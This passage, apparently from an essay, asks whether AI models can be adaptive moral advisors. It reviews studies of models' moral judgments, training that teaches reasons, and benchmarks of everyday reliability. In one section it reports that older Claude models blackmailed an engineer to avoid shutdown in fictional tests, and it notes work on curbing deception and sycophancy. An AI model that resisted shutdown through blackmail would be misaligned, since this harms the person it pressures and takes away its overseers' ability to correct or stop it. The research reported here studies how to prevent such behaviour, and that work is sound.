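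Larger models came closer to people, with distance roughly proportional to size to the power of −0.10. At that rate, a model with ten times as many parameters would be about 21% less distant, and halving the distance through size alone would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Size accounted for only about half of the variation between models, and Takemoto had to use published estimates of the size of commercial models. Models that reasoned at length before answering also came closer to people, especially the small ones. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so there was little time for a difference to appear.

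This is weak evidence about what an advisor needs. All nine factors were on the list before any model saw a dilemma, so the study measured how models weigh considerations that someone else had already found. It also compared models with a group average, which a model can match closely while misrepresenting the group's members. A model that matched the average perfectly would give Ruth and Daniel the same advice.

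The larger models also differed less from one another. Takemoto leaves open whether they are converging on a single moral outlook or just becoming more consistent. Consistency would be good for any advisor, but a single outlook would make it harder for an advisor to adopt the priorities of very different users, unless it could set that outlook aside when it learned theirs.

### Whether training in moral reasoning carries over

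Developers of general chatbots also face the frame problem when they write rules for their models. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), no document can anticipate every value that might come up in Claude's millions of daily conversations. In an earlier analysis of 700,000 conversations, the company found more than 3,000 distinct values in Claude's responses, compared with the nine on Savulescu and Maslen's list. Some of the 3,000, such as rigour, aren't moral values. Because written guidance can't cover every case, Anthropic aims to give Claude good judgment to apply in context.

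OpenAI made a similar argument in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). The Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI reorganised it around five values and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. That is a good reason to want judgment, but it doesn't show that training can produce it. An advisor has this kind of judgment only if what it learned in one kind of situation carries over to others.

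Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give the most encouraging evidence that it can. Older Claude models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of material and measured how often it still misbehaved in three such tests. (A token is a word or word fragment.)

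| Training material | Amount | Misbehaviour afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, and the AI reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with the reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The examples in the second row all showed the right behaviour in situations very like the tests, but barely helped. Examples that also gave reasons worked far better. In the last row's conversations, the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, while in the tests the AI has the dilemma and must act. Surprisingly, this training worked as well as 28 times as much material that closely resembled the tests. The resulting model also did best on a wider audit of its behaviour, which training on examples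 close to the tests had not improved.

The results depended on the quality of the advice. Before training, the team had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written account of its values. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of 1%. Kutasov and colleagues think the material worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers, but they say they don't fully understand why some of their methods succeed.

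These results are only partly encouraging for a moral advisor. A model can evidently learn something from reasons that applies well beyond the cases it has seen, and it can learn this from giving advice. But each test had a plainly wrong option, and the model passed by not taking it. Ruth's decision about her flight has no such option. Learning never to blackmail anyone is different from learning how much more family should count when a parent is dying. The rewriting also made all the advice consistent with a single document, so it might make a model's advice steadier without making it any better suited to Daniel.

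In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about different sets of intended values, then trained them on identical examples. The models generalised to different values, so what they learned from the examples depended on what they had read beforehand. Similarly, Ruth's plane ticket alone doesn't show whether the facts or her priorities had changed. If the same is true of personal records, a page in which Ruth explains what she cares about could change what a model learns from ten years of her emails, though nobody seems to have tested this.

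Anthropic's researchers disagree somewhat about how well such training usually works. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues had highlighted the techniques that generalised best in their study. The two accounts are compatible, since the direct training in that study also failed to generalise. Together they suggest that a developer can't assume a model has learned a principle because it behaves well in cases like the ones it trained on, and has to test it in quite different ones.

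Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had more success with faults that researchers can already measure, such as deception and sycophancy. They had AI agents devise training methods for ten of these faults. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This makes it more likely that developers can stop an advisor from flattering Owen about his sister. Teaching it to follow his considered priorities is harder, because no standard test measures whether an advisor does so.

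### How reliable the understanding is

An advisor also has to understand situations every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for this consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants.

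Suppose an advisor handles any one question properly 97% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and someone asks it a question every week for a year. The chance that it makes no mistakes that year is 0.97⁵², or about one in five. Most of its mistakes might be trivial, but the user can't know in advance which week will bring a serious one.

The exam probably makes leading models look less reliable than they would be in a conversation about Ruth's mother. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly. Visual perception, such as counting coffee mugs in a photograph, accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and Ruth's conversation doesn't depend on it. None of the exam's categories is moral. The exam still shows that these systems have uneven abilities. Kelly and colleagues contrast the models' mistakes on easy tasks with AI's gold-medal performance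 in a world programming final and with formally verified progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids flow. Skill at the hardest tasks evidently doesn't guarantee competence at easy ones, so "generally intelligent" is a poor description, even a rough one, of what an advisor needs to be.

SimpleBench comes a little closer to testing everyday understanding. Its 200 or so written questions cover social intelligence, physical reasoning and trick questions. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. A claim on the benchmark's website that this beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, has since been crossed out. Nine people is a very small comparison group, and choosing the right answer from a list is easier than noticing, unprompted, that Mrs Hale keeps looking at the clock because her husband is at home. Still,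 it has become hard to argue that language models lack ordinary common sense about people.

### What each form of adaptation needs

General intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for an adaptive advisor. The advisor can do without it by asking people about their priorities. Ruth can say during the conversation that family matters more to her this time, so the advisor doesn't have to predict her priorities in every situation, as Liu and colleagues assume it would. It does have to understand enough to ask about the right thing and use the answer.

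General intelligence isn't enough, because a brilliant stranger still wouldn't know Ruth. One of Liu and colleagues' main arguments is that people partly construct their priorities as they choose. If so, some priorities don't exist until the moment of choice, and no machine could reliably predict them, however intelligent. A generally intelligent advisor therefore couldn't meet their requirement either, if it is taken literally.

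| What the advisor adapts to | Skill at nearly every task | Understanding of human situations | Knowledge of the person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different cases of one listed kind | Not needed | People can supply it by choosing the features and spotting exceptions | Not needed |
| One person's priorities in such cases | Not needed | As above | A few dozen decisions may be enough |
| Everyday situations of any kind | Not needed, if the advisor knows when to send someone to an expert | Needed, and broad | Not needed |
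| One person's priorities in any everyday situation | As above | Needed, and broad | Needed, partly through questions |

Small statistical models can already handle the first two rows, at least in experiments involving kidney patients. For everyday situations, the best models of late 2026 probably have most of the understanding an advisor needs. They can name the considerations in a case about as fully as experts do, and training in reasons can carry over to situations that look quite different. Nobody has shown that they use this understanding consistently enough for their advice to change in response to the mother's request but not to Ruth's complaints about the drains.

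AI moral advisors are weakest at adapting to the individual. In the kidney studies, most of the older language models improved little when given a person's earlier decisions, and it isn't known whether newer ones would improve more. In a first conversation with Ruth, a chatbot has no information about her except what she types, however capable it is. Greater intelligence might help it make more of what she says, but she would still have to tell it that her mother asked for no visitors.
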